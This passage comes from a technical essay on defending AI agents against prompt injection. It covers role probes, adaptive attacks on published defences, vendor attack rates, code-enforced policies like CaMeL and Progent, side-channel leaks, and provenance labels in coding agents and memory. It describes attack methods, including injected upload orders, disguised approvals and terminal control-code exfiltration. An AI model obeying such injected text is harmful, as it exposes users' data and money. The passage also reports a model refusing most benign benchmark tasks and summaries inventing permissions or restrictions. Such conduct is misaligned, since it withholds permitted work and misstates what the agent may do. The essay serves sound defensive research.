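If they had trained a probe on ordinary conversations, it could have learned that questions come from users and never looked at the tags, which is why they used identical web text under every tag. For each token t, the probe receives hₜ, the numbers that represent the token inside the model, and returns probabilities such as

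P(user | hₜ)

which is how strongly the model represents that token as user text.

Besides the gardening conversation, the test covered 200 real conversations in each of four models, with the users' messages moved inside tool tags. The probability for "user" still averaged between 76% and 88%, and the probability for "tool" never passed 20%. If the tags had determined the role, the probability for "user" should have dropped to about zero.

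They then tested whether the measurement predicts what an agent does. An agent with access to a secret file had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload the file. The instruction was always the same, but the surrounding text varied across 212 templates. They ran the probe before the model generated any text. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts where the probe gave the instruction the lowest probability of being user text, and in 70% of those where it gave the highest.

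That is strong evidence that the probes measure something connected with the failure, but it doesn't prove the cause. A probe shows only that information is present in a model's activations, and the model may not use it. Changing the surrounding text may also have made the instruction more persuasive for some other reason, although the relationship held when Ye and colleagues controlled for the role that each template claimed. A stronger test would change the activations while keeping the text the same. The probes are also linear, so they can find a role only if the model stores it as a direction in its activations. The evidence comes from just four models of moderate size, from 20 to 120 billion parameters.

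Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injections by recognising familiar attacks rather than by tracking where text came from. The weak format scores in IH-BENCHMARK fit that account. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect scores fit it less well, because they include the harmless-looking format changes. The larger models may track sources better, or Opus 4.6 may have learned to spot the sort of template the benchmark uses.

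If the account is right, a model should do worse against an attack that doesn't look like one. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) compared a stock injection with text written to blend into a financial, legal or general document. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all 90 stock attempts but gave in to 14.4% of the blended ones. The attack success rate barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.1% with the stock injection to 22.2% with blended text, and fell for Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 38.9% to 21.1%. The prediction therefore held clearly for only one small model out of three. The attacks also aimed to change the agent's conclusion, such as an investment's risk rating, and false analysis can do that without giving any instructions. Some of Haiku's failures therefore came from believing false claims, which no ranking of instructions would prevent.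 Haiku's results still show that a model can resist every attack in a fixed set and fail when the attack is written differently.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The strongest evidence against trained defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, using a method suited to each.

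The study used four kinds of attacker, each of which repeatedly tried an attack, checked how close it came to succeeding, and revised it. The first followed gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change a model's output, and needed access to the model's internals. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The third was an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested changes to the most promising attempts. The fourth consisted of more than 500 people in an online competition.

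Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, deal only with jailbreaks, and the automated attackers beat them in 98% and 100% of cases. These are the results for the other ten:

| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The prompt repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
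| StruQ | Training on fixed examples of injections | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | A later version of SecAlign's training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A detector checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Above 80% |
| MELON | A second run with a different request reveals calls that the tool results caused | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

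The benchmarks and goals differ from row to row, so only figures within a row can be compared, and the table can't be used to rank the defences. The Data Sentinel figure measures how accurately the misled model performed the attacker's task. AgentDojo's static attacks had a success rate of 2% against Meta SecAlign and rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

Human attackers did better than any program. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers in 100%. A scenario counts as beaten if any participant beat it, so the 100% doesn't measure how often one person's attempt works. The large public competition that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite had a similar outcome.

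Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attackers' computing power, and they let those attacking the detectors see the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Security researchers normally test under such conditions because a defence that works only against attackers with little computing power or information tends not to last. But a customer writing to a shop has no such advantages, so the percentages don't predict what a shop would experience.

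The results are also worst for training on attacks prepared in advance, the method used for StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues point out that in research on image classifiers, only training that searches for new attacks while the model is learning gave real robustness. OpenAI's IH-Challenge, published five months later and co-written by Nasr, trains models this way. Its own adaptive tests suggest that this makes attacks considerably harder but still possible.

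### What the laboratories report about their own models

Newer models do much better than those that Nasr and colleagues attacked. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, two months before Opus 5.5, its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) compared it with rivals on a test from the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results:

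| Model | Attacker succeeds on 1 attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not quoted | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not quoted | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | not quoted | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not quoted | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not quoted | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, Anthropic developed this test with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 28 scenarios involving coding, tools and screens, and 1,130 attacks that work in many settings. It replaced an older test on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. The government partners lend the test some credibility, but the table that ranks Anthropic's models first comes from Anthropic itself. With 1,130 ready-made attacks, the test also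 sounds closer to a large static test than to the determined, tailored attack that Nasr and colleagues recommend.

How well a model resists attack depends heavily on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reviewed the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which had perfect scores on IH-BENCHMARK's tool conflicts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A developer who relied only on the coding result or the benchmark would have badly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate a graphical interface.

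Some attack figures describe the model alone, while others describe the whole product. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The drop came from the safeguards Anthropic added, so the 0.5% doesn't measure the model's own ability to rank instructions. The model had also improved on Sonnet 4.6, against which 50.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. The equivalent figure for Mythos Preview, which wasn't generally available, was 5.9%.

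The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a real achievement, though 129 isn't a large number. If the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, a true failure rate of up to 2.3% would still produce no successful attacks at least one time in twenty. The risk may be higher than this estimate suggests, because attackers don't choose at random.

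OpenAI has published fewer comparable results. Its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors (the links between ChatGPT and outside services). It gave a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. Outsiders can't tell from this how well the model would resist attacks that OpenAI hadn't seen.

### Success over repeated attempts

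For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success, worked out earlier for a hundred tickets, is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for the November 2025 model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. With p at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is a little high, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

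The likeliest reason is that some cases are harder than others. The reported figure is then an average over n cases, each with its own probability pᵢ:

average = (1/n) × Σ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

which is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average p. Suppose that 37% of the cases can't be broken at all, and that each attempt on the other 63% works 7.5% of the time. That mixture predicts 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the reported numbers. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't establish that 37% of cases are safe. It does show how a curve can flatten out when an attacker has exhausted the easy cases, and why multiplying up a single-attempt rate can overstate the danger.

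The screen-based results for Opus 4.6 show the same effect more strongly. With a 17.8% attack success rate per attempt, eight independent attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success, but the reported figure was 78.6% after 200 attempts. Opus 5's results are closer to what independent attempts would give, with a reported 2.0% within 15 attempts against an expected 3.0%.

The flattening is less reassuring for a shop than it may appear, because an attacker needs only one kind of ticket that gets the agent to issue an improper refund.

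### What a lower rate is worth

Even so, a model that fails less often prevents losses. If 100 fraudsters each sent the shop 15 hostile tickets, and the rates from Anthropic's comparison applied, about 20 would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol and two against Opus 5. With refunds capped at £50 and one refund per successful fraudster, the shop would lose about £1,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol and £100 with Opus 5. Most of the injections that Google found on the public web were crude, and well-trained models are best at ignoring crude injections. Nasr and colleagues similarly think detectors are still worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

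The shop can also partly control the number of attempts. At Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7%, an attacker has a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but only 13% in three. An orchestrator that sends a customer's tickets to an employee after two suspicious ones makes the same model considerably safer, provided the attacker can't open another account.

This reply is weakest against an attacker who prepares. An attacker can often rent the same model, build a rough copy of the shop's agent and practise on it as much as they like. The failed attempts then happen where the shop can't see them, before the first hostile ticket arrives, so the success rate for a first attempt understates the risk. A shop can accept that if the worst result is a £50 refund or a ticket wrongly marked urgent. It would be reckless to rely on the same odds for an agent that can export the whole customer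 database, because a single successful attack could expose all of it.

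## Does enforcement outside the model hold under attack?

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, which were trained models, prompt wording and detectors. They did not test CaMeL, Fides or Progent, which enforce rules in code. Most of the evidence for these three systems comes from fixed benchmarks, as it once did for the twelve, but Narisetty and colleagues think code is plausibly a harder target. An attacker who misleads the model still needs an action that the rules allow or that the software fails to stop.

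A single attack success rate can hide very different failures. Suppose the shop's code blocks automatic refunds above £50. If the right wording in a ticket could get a £400 refund past code that was working correctly, the guarantee would be broken and the shop would need a new design. If a customer lies to get a £40 refund, the shop loses money, but the guarantee has held because it never covered refunds of £50 or less. If a programming error makes the check skip refunds issued in batches, the design is sound and the shop needs to fix the bug.

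### An adaptive attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the model that writes Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace settings, paired each with every attacker goal in the same setting, and ran the full set three times. They left out the travel setting because the model kept getting stuck in long loops there.

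By default, Progent lets the model that writes the rules loosen them during a task, so Narisetty and colleagues aimed their adaptive attack at that model. The injected text presented the attacker's action as a routine step that someone had already approved, to try to get the model to permit it.

| Measure | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
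| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Against Progent, the adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one, but it did better on banking tasks and worse on Slack tasks. The percentages work out to 8 successes in 216 banking attempts, compared with 4 for the standard attack, and 5 in 120 Slack attempts, compared with 13. These numbers are small, and the repeated runs add little independent evidence because they used the same cases at the least random setting. No attack succeeded on the workspace tasks, even against the undefended agent, so those tasks can't be used to compare the defences. Without them, the average attack success rate was 38.7% with no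 defence, 6.3% for the standard attack on Progent and 3.9% for the adaptive attack.

A weak attack could produce the same result as a strong defence. To succeed, the injected text had to persuade the agent to try the action, and the rules had to permit it:

success rate = P(agent tries the action) × P(rules permit it, if the agent tries)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent tries the attacker's action in 40% of standard attacks and the rules permit 10% of those attempts, so 4% of attacks succeed. A milder, more innocent-sounding attack might persuade the agent only 10% of the time but get through the rules in 25% of those attempts, so 2.5% succeed. The success rate would fall even though the attacker had become much better at getting past the rules. Narisetty and colleagues suspect something similar happened, because the disguise also softened the order to the agent. They didn't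 run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, which would have shown how persuasive it was.

LaunchSafe's researchers also tried only one attack template, which was written by hand rather than found by automated search and wasn't limited to actions the rules already allowed. Progent's creators reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, so the two groups agree, but neither result shows what a determined attacker could do. LaunchSafe's paper is not peer-reviewed, and the company has a commercial interest in the outcome because it builds its agent-security products on this kind of enforcement. The paper is still fairly candid, and calls Progent's robustness against a serious, optimised attack "still unproven".

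In this setup, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Utility fell by roughly half on Slack and workspace tasks but stayed the same on banking tasks. Shi and colleagues had found almost no loss of utility when GPT-4o wrote the rules, so a small model's poor rules may explain some of the drop.

### When a model writes the rules

An attack that succeeds against Progent in this test may have used a call that the rules allowed, either because they were too broad from the start or because the model widened them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, measured how much the rules matter by running Progent with handwritten and LLM-written ones. No attack succeeded on either AgentDojo or Agent Security Bench with the handwritten rules, while 2.7% succeeded on AgentDojo and 6.3% on Agent Security Bench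 with the LLM-written rules.

The hand-written rules drew on a lot of prior knowledge about the tasks, which a developer wouldn't have for requests nobody has made yet. The agent also completed fewer of AgentDojo's tasks with them (72.2%) than with the LLM's rules (77.3%) or with no defence (80.4%).

Ji and colleagues then went through the logs of failed defences, including detectors and trained models, and traced the failures to six causes.

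| Cause | Example from the tests |
|---|---|
| Loose control over which tools run | A planner chose an attacker's tool because its function resembled that of the right one |
| Loose control over arguments | A plan allowed a payment, and the agent paid the attacker |
| Incomplete isolation | An error message carried hostile text to the model that plans the task |
| Mistakes by a model acting as judge | A checking model decided that creating an account might help with a research question |
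| Gaps in the rules | The rules limited which file the agent could read but not whom it could pay |
| Training that didn't carry over | A model possibly trained mainly on injections in documents did poorly on injections in tool results |

The gap in the rules arose when Progent used an LLM to write them. A user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The LLM correctly restricted the agent to reading that file, but it let the payment tool send money to anyone, so text inside the bill could change the recipient. The code enforced the rules as written. An attacker didn't need to influence the LLM that wrote them, because the gap existed before the agent opened the bill.

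### Harm through permitted actions

An attacker who can't add an action can try to misuse one that the user's task already needs. Narisetty and colleagues left this attack for future work, but Ji and colleagues had already tried a version of it on four other defences, including CaMeL. They used an LLM to rewrite 949 AgentDojo injections so that, where possible, the attacker's goal required the same tools as the user's request, or similar ones.

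Against CaMeL, the success rate doubled from 0.95% for the original attacks to 1.90% for the rewritten ones (9 cases to 18). Against IsolateGPT, a plan-then-execute design, it rose from 0.48% to 1.91%. Both rates remained low, and some of the increase may come from the scoring, because an LLM judged the rewritten attacks while AgentDojo's own code judged the originals. Ji and colleagues ran CaMeL without the parts that a developer has to configure by hand, so the CaMeL figures mostly reflect its fixed program and are weak evidence about a deployment with good policies.

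Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, looked for attacks that existing benchmarks miss. They describe each injection by nine binary properties, including whether the instruction is conditional, whether it concerns the same subject as the user's task, and whether it aims to change the agent's actions or only the content of those actions. Values of two different properties can be paired in 144 ways, and 19 of those pairs did not occur in any attack across nine benchmarks.

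The researchers then took 40 workspace cases from AgentDojo and had an LLM rewrite the attack in each to be conditional, on the same subject as the task, and aimed only at content. For example, an attack on content might tell the agent to report an invoice total of $50 instead of $500. Such attacks are a hard test for CaMeL because its guarantee doesn't cover false values.

On the original 40 cases, no attack succeeded against any configuration, including GPT-5.6-Luna with no defence. On the new cases, several attacks succeeded against most configurations. The last column gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each count, if these cases were a random sample.

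| Configuration | Successes in 40 new cases | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 | 17.5% | 9–32% |
| CaMeL | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4–13% |
| PromptArmor, an LLM that removes injections | 3 | 7.5% | 3–20% |
| DeBERTa, a small detector model | 3 | 7.5% | 3–20% |
| MELON | 8 | 20.0% | 10–35% |
| Meta SecAlign, a different underlying model | 7 | 17.5% | 9–32% |

The same undefended model went from no failures to seven, which is enough to show that the original cases were a poor guide. The evidence that CaMeL helps is only suggestive. If each of the eight successful attacks on the undefended agent and CaMeL had been equally likely to succeed against either one, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still happen about 7% of the time. The difference between CaMeL's one failure and PromptArmor's three is almost no evidence about which is safer.

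The difference in utility is much clearer. CaMeL completed the user's task in 11 of the new cases (27.5%), and PromptArmor in 36 (90%). CaMeL's low completion rate makes its security result harder to interpret, because an attack on the content of an email can't succeed if the program fails before it writes the email. Chang and colleagues didn't tune the new cases against any of the defences, so an attacker who knew which defence the shop used might do better.

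AgentDojo may also be losing its value as a test of new models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 user tasks even with no attack present. They suspect that the model associates the benchmark's environment with attacks. If so, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo could be partly due to the model recognising the test.

An attack can cause harm without a tool call. In a publicly documented attack that Chang and colleagues describe, an instruction in a spreadsheet got a command-line assistant to include a control code in its answer. The model only wrote text, but the terminal program that displayed the answer acted on the code and sent spreadsheet data out in a network request. A reference monitor in front of the agent's tools would have had nothing to check. The developer would have needed to treat displaying the answer as an action and remove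 control codes before displaying it.

Checking actions individually leaves another gap. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, notes that CaMeL can permit several data transfers that are each acceptable alone but harmful together.

Fides has a deliberate gap, because its policies can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, the published evaluation of Fides never used this option. The evaluation's zero attack success rate therefore doesn't cover a shop whose policy accepts an untrusted "yes" on whether a refund is due.

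### When the software doesn't match the design

Ji and colleagues found a case in which CaMeL's privileged model did read untrusted content. A user asked for a restaurant booking based on ratings, and CaMeL's program tried to convert the text of a review into a number. The conversion failed, and the error message quoted the review, including an injected instruction. The system returned the error to the privileged model so it could repair the program. The model then added the hotel reservation the attacker wanted.

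CaMeL's design never called for the privileged model to read reviews, so the attack exposed a flaw in the implementation rather than in the design. A developer can fix the leak by removing untrusted text from error messages. An active policy on hotel bookings might also have blocked the reservation. Still, a developer can't assume that an implementation provides a guarantee just because its design does.

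CaMeL also has side channels, which leak information through something other than the data the system tracks, such as whether a program stops or how long it takes. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated two in their own system. In one, something visible from outside depended indirectly on private data. In the other, an attacker triggered an error, and whether it occurred revealed something private. They also discussed timing leaks, which their implementation reduces.

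*The LLMbda Calculus* describes two such leaks. The first comes from lines of a program that don't run. Suppose a program sets a customer's status to "standard" and changes it to "under investigation" only if an internal fraud note says so. The interpreter marks the status as private when it makes the change, but otherwise it never reaches that line and the status keeps its public label. The unchanged status then reveals that the customer isn't under investigation, which is information from the private note. Researchers knew about this problem long before language models, and it affects any system that updates labels only on the branch it takes.

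The second leak comes from retries. Whether a policy blocks a run may depend on private data, so someone who can see that a run was blocked learns one bit. Most systems of this kind tolerate a leak that small. But CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary retry loop that doesn't track labels, so an attacker who can cause repeated runs could learn a secret one bit at a time. Fourteen bits are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384 and there are only 10,000 possible PINs.

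An attacker can exploit either leak only if the program has the right structure, and in CaMeL the attacker doesn't write the program. For a single agent, at least, the leaks also threaten the secrecy of data more than the choice of actions. The missed branch matters more in a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits it from CaMeL and may therefore let some untrusted text reach the next agent's privileged model. Multi-CaMeL avoids the other leak because it doesn't retry failed runs.

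One response is to prove that the interpreter is correct. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and developers must mark each exception explicitly. Its machine-checked proofs cover the interpreter that runs the agent. With its checks always on, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's utility. The two successful attacks show that proofs about how labels spread don't guarantee that every attack will fail.

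### Moving the rules to a command line

The tests of Progent and CaMeL so far used agents with separate, named tools. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted both defences to an agent whose only tool runs commands on a Linux system. The adapted Progent broke each command into its parts and compared them with a list of permitted operations. The "CaMeL-style" version took its rules only from the user's request and never changed them, but it lacked CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The paper tested five models on about 200 combinations of task and attack in each configuration.

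| Model | Undefended | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

Neither defence measurably reduced attack success for any model. The only clear change was an increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent. Nguyen and colleagues also found that Progent cut utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which they measured it. By contrast, Meta SecAlign's training reduced attack success from 25.8% to 11.5% on a small Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% on a larger one.

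Nguyen and colleagues counted successful attacks in a way that favours training, so this is weaker evidence for training over enforcement than it looks. An LLM judge read each agent's reasoning and actions and was told to call the agent compromised if it followed the injection even partially. An agent that adopted the attacker's goal but had its command blocked could therefore count as a successful attack, even though nothing harmful ran. Training lowers this score directly because it changes what the model tries to do, while a check on commands may prevent the harm without lowering the score. INFUSE also has code that inspects the final state of the system, which would measure blocked commands more fairly, but the published comparison of these defences uses the judge's score.

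The scoring doesn't explain the lost utility or why attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded four times as often with Progent as without it. The lost utility suggests that the rules didn't suit the work. Jing had also found that rules about the text of commands miss many ways of doing the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusions to their own adaptations, but a developer can't expect to match Progent's published results on a command line by copying the rule format alone.

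## Does the orchestrator keep track of where text came from?

A trained model ranks instructions by message role, and systems such as Fides check actions against provenance labels. Both depend on the orchestrator to attach the right role or label. If the orchestrator labels a customer's sentence as the employee's, even a perfectly trained model will follow it, and a correctly working check will allow the resulting action.

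*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) reported that models in six coding agents mostly resisted instructions they saw as tool output, but followed the same instructions when the software presented them as coming from a user. Narisetty and colleagues think every system they surveyed under-specifies how labels are assigned, and they expect real deployments to fail at that step.

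### Strangers' text on a trusted route

Orchestrators mostly label text by the route it took. Text from the chat box gets the user role, and text returned by a tool gets the tool role. This works only if each route carries text from one kind of author. If an employee pastes a customer's email into the chat box, the email gets the same authority as the employee's own instructions. Narisetty and colleagues observe that labelling schemes assume the user's input is trusted, so the email is mislabelled from the start and every later step relies on the wrong label.

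OpenAI wants its models to infer where pasted text begins. A chat window can often detect a paste directly, so the orchestrator could mark the text as quoted and the model would not have to infer this. But instructions the user wrote elsewhere and pasted in would also lose their authority.

This problem is bigger for coding agents, because many of them automatically load instruction files from the project folder. Usually the user or a colleague wrote these files, but a project downloaded from the internet can include a stranger's instruction file with the same name.

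Products differ in how much authority they give such a file. Claude Code delivers it as a user message after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also uses the user role. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes a user message that combines "user instructions" from several sources, and a copy of Codex's *AGENTS.md* documentation links the project files to that message. Cursor's *Rules* describes the equivalent files as "system-level instructions". Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files* doesn't specify a role for Gemini CLI, and OpenCode documents only the order in which it assembles the text.

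| Coding agent | Project file | Where its text goes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md | A user message after the system prompt |
| Codex | AGENTS.md | A user message of combined instructions |
| Cursor | Project rules or AGENTS.md | "System-level instructions" at the start of the context |
| Gemini CLI | GEMINI.md | Sent with every prompt, role not stated |
| OpenCode | AGENTS.md | Initial instructions, after the system prompt and any guidance for outside tools and skills |

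Codex, Cursor and Claude Code also give project rules priority over preferences the user has saved for all projects. That is sensible when the rules set a team's coding style, but risky when the project comes from a stranger.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an AGENTS file that the model reads through a tool has no authority of its own. When Codex itself loads the file, the same text has the same authority as a user message, and the model has less reason to treat it as untrusted.

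Some instruction files load partway through a task. Claude Code adds them from a subfolder when it reads other files there, and Gemini CLI does much the same when a tool opens a folder. A file written for one product can also affect another. GitHub lists AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md among the files its Copilot CLI reads.

Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's instruction file imports text from outside the working folder. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people commit to a shared project. The approval dialog lists the files, so a user can approve them without reading them. Cursor lets users import rules from a GitHub project and stores them in a folder named after that project. The folder name records where the rules came from, but Cursor doesn't say that they rank below other rules.

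Skills raise the same question. A skill is saved instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a repeatable job. A user who installs one chooses to trust its author. But as OpenAI's *Customization* explains, Codex skills can also be stored inside a project, and someone who downloads the project may not know they are there.

### The no-increase rule

Getting the first label right is not enough, because agents constantly copy and rewrite text. The orchestrator also needs a rule for those later steps: no step may give content more authority than it had when it entered. For text made from several sources, that means

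authority of the result ≤ lowest authority among its sources

A text's sources are all the input the model had processed when it generated the text. Fides combines labels in the same way for the same reason. Only an endorsement can raise the text's authority, and it should cover something specific, such as one refund.

Suppose a customer writes in ticket 4127 that a manager has already approved a £400 refund. The sentence should keep its label like this:

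| Step | What the agent has | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the ticket | The customer's sentence, in a tool message | Untrusted, from ticket 4127 |
| The agent summarises a long conversation | "The customer says a manager approved £400" | Untrusted, from ticket 4127 |
| The agent saves a note to memory | "Ticket 4127: customer claims approval for £400" | Untrusted, from ticket 4127 |
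| A new session loads the note a week later | The same note, presented as data | Untrusted, from ticket 4127 |
| An employee checks with the manager and approves | A new record: £400 refund approved for ticket 4127 | Trusted, from the employee, for this refund only |

If the summary in the second step leaves out "the customer says", the note in memory becomes a statement that a manager approved the refund, and a week later nothing in it shows that the claim came from the customer. Careful wording helps, but a model can reword a sentence at any step, so the orchestrator has to store the label separately from the text. The employee's approval creates a new record, which the refund tool can check, and leaves the old note's label unchanged.

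### Summaries that create permissions

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so long-running agents replace most of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces an instruction that Codex has used for compaction. The instruction tells the model to include progress, constraints, user preferences and next steps, but does not tell it to record where each of these came from.

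According to Bolin, Codex now uses an OpenAI service that returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted record of the model's understanding of the conversation. An orchestrator can't read this record, so it can't label individual sentences in it. To follow the no-increase rule, it would have to give the whole record the lowest label of anything in the conversation.

*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) measured how often summaries get permissions wrong when nobody is attacking. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, worked on simulated tasks while a ledger recorded what they were allowed to do. Partway through, the model wrote a summary, the software deleted the history, and a fresh copy of the model continued from the summary alone. In one set of runs, 0.1% of Qwen's summaries and 1.3% of gpt-oss's included a permission that the ledger didn't support.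 Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%.

Those figures are probably underestimates, because an error counted only if two AI readers agreed on it, and they read only the summaries that a simple program had flagged. A human who checked 60 of the same items found more errors than the AI readers did.

The origins of the false permissions are more worrying than their number. Of the 42 that Chu traced, 18 came from approvals that were later withdrawn. Another 21 came from passing comments by people with no power to approve anything, for instance that a certain kind of change didn't need approval. The summary turned these comments into permission. A customer's claim about a manager could gain authority in the same way.

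False permissions also seemed to affect what the next copy did. When Chu replaced them with neutral filler, unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, they fell only from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. The size of the effect is uncertain because of this smaller drop and because Chu decided to pool the first results after seeing them. Adding a correct statement of the permissions only partly overrode a false approval Chu had planted. It therefore seems safer to keep approvals out of summaries and have the tools check a record that the model can't rewrite.

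Chu replaced the prompt's vague warning that some actions need approval with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from. On a type of task not used to develop this fix, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

After Claude Code compacts a conversation into a summary, it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md file from disk, so the instructions in that file are kept, but instructions that the user gave only in conversation may be lost. An orchestrator could similarly preserve the employee's messages by having code copy them word for word and presenting the summary as data.

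### Notes that outlast their source

Memory carries text from one session to the next. Claude Code has an automatic memory, on by default, where Claude saves notes about the user's preferences, corrections and ongoing work. An index of these notes, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, loads at the start of every session. The notes have a field for their type and can have one for the time of the last change, but Anthropic describes no field for their source.

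Claude Code also deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes, so a note can outlast the only record of whether it came from the user or from a web page. The user can open and edit the notes, which are plain text, but may no longer be able to trace a suspicious one to its source.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record evidence, calls this area underdeveloped. It recommends storing each memory's source, when the agent wrote it, how it has changed and where the agent has used it. It also recommends trusting a memory more or less depending on whether it came from the user, a tool result or another agent's message. Some evidence suggests that such records help. Chu describes a 2026 benchmark by Zhan and colleagues in which attaching information about authority to memories sharply reduced unauthorised actions.

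A strict no-increase rule makes memory less useful. Suppose the employee tells the support agent to keep all replies short, and the agent saves this preference after reading a ticket. The ticket could have influenced the note, so the note counts as untrusted even though it is accurate. If all the notes share one label, a single ticket lowers the trust level of the whole file. The orchestrator can reduce this problem by labelling each note separately and using code to copy the employee's exact words instead of having the model restate them.

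### Work for another agent or another day

When one agent gives a task to another, the orchestrator has to present the task under some message role. The user role fits because the task is what the second agent was started to do, but a model wrote the task, possibly after reading a ticket. This confusion about the task's source makes possible the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. An agent framework without multi-CaMeL's separate channels could at least label the task with the sources of everything the first agent had read, so that a refund proposed by the second agent would still need the employee's approval.

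Scheduled tasks raise the same problem later, when they run. A task that the employee typed should run with the employee's authority, but one that the agent wrote for itself after reading a ticket should have no more authority than the ticket, even if it looks official when it starts a new session. It makes sense to get approval when the agent creates the task, because nobody may be watching when it runs.

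### Tool descriptions as untrusted content

Tool definitions normally count as the developer's text. But many agents get some of their tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to such servers. The server supplies each tool's name, description and input format. The model relies on the description to decide when to use the tool and what data to give it, so a dishonest description can mislead the agent before it opens any tickets.

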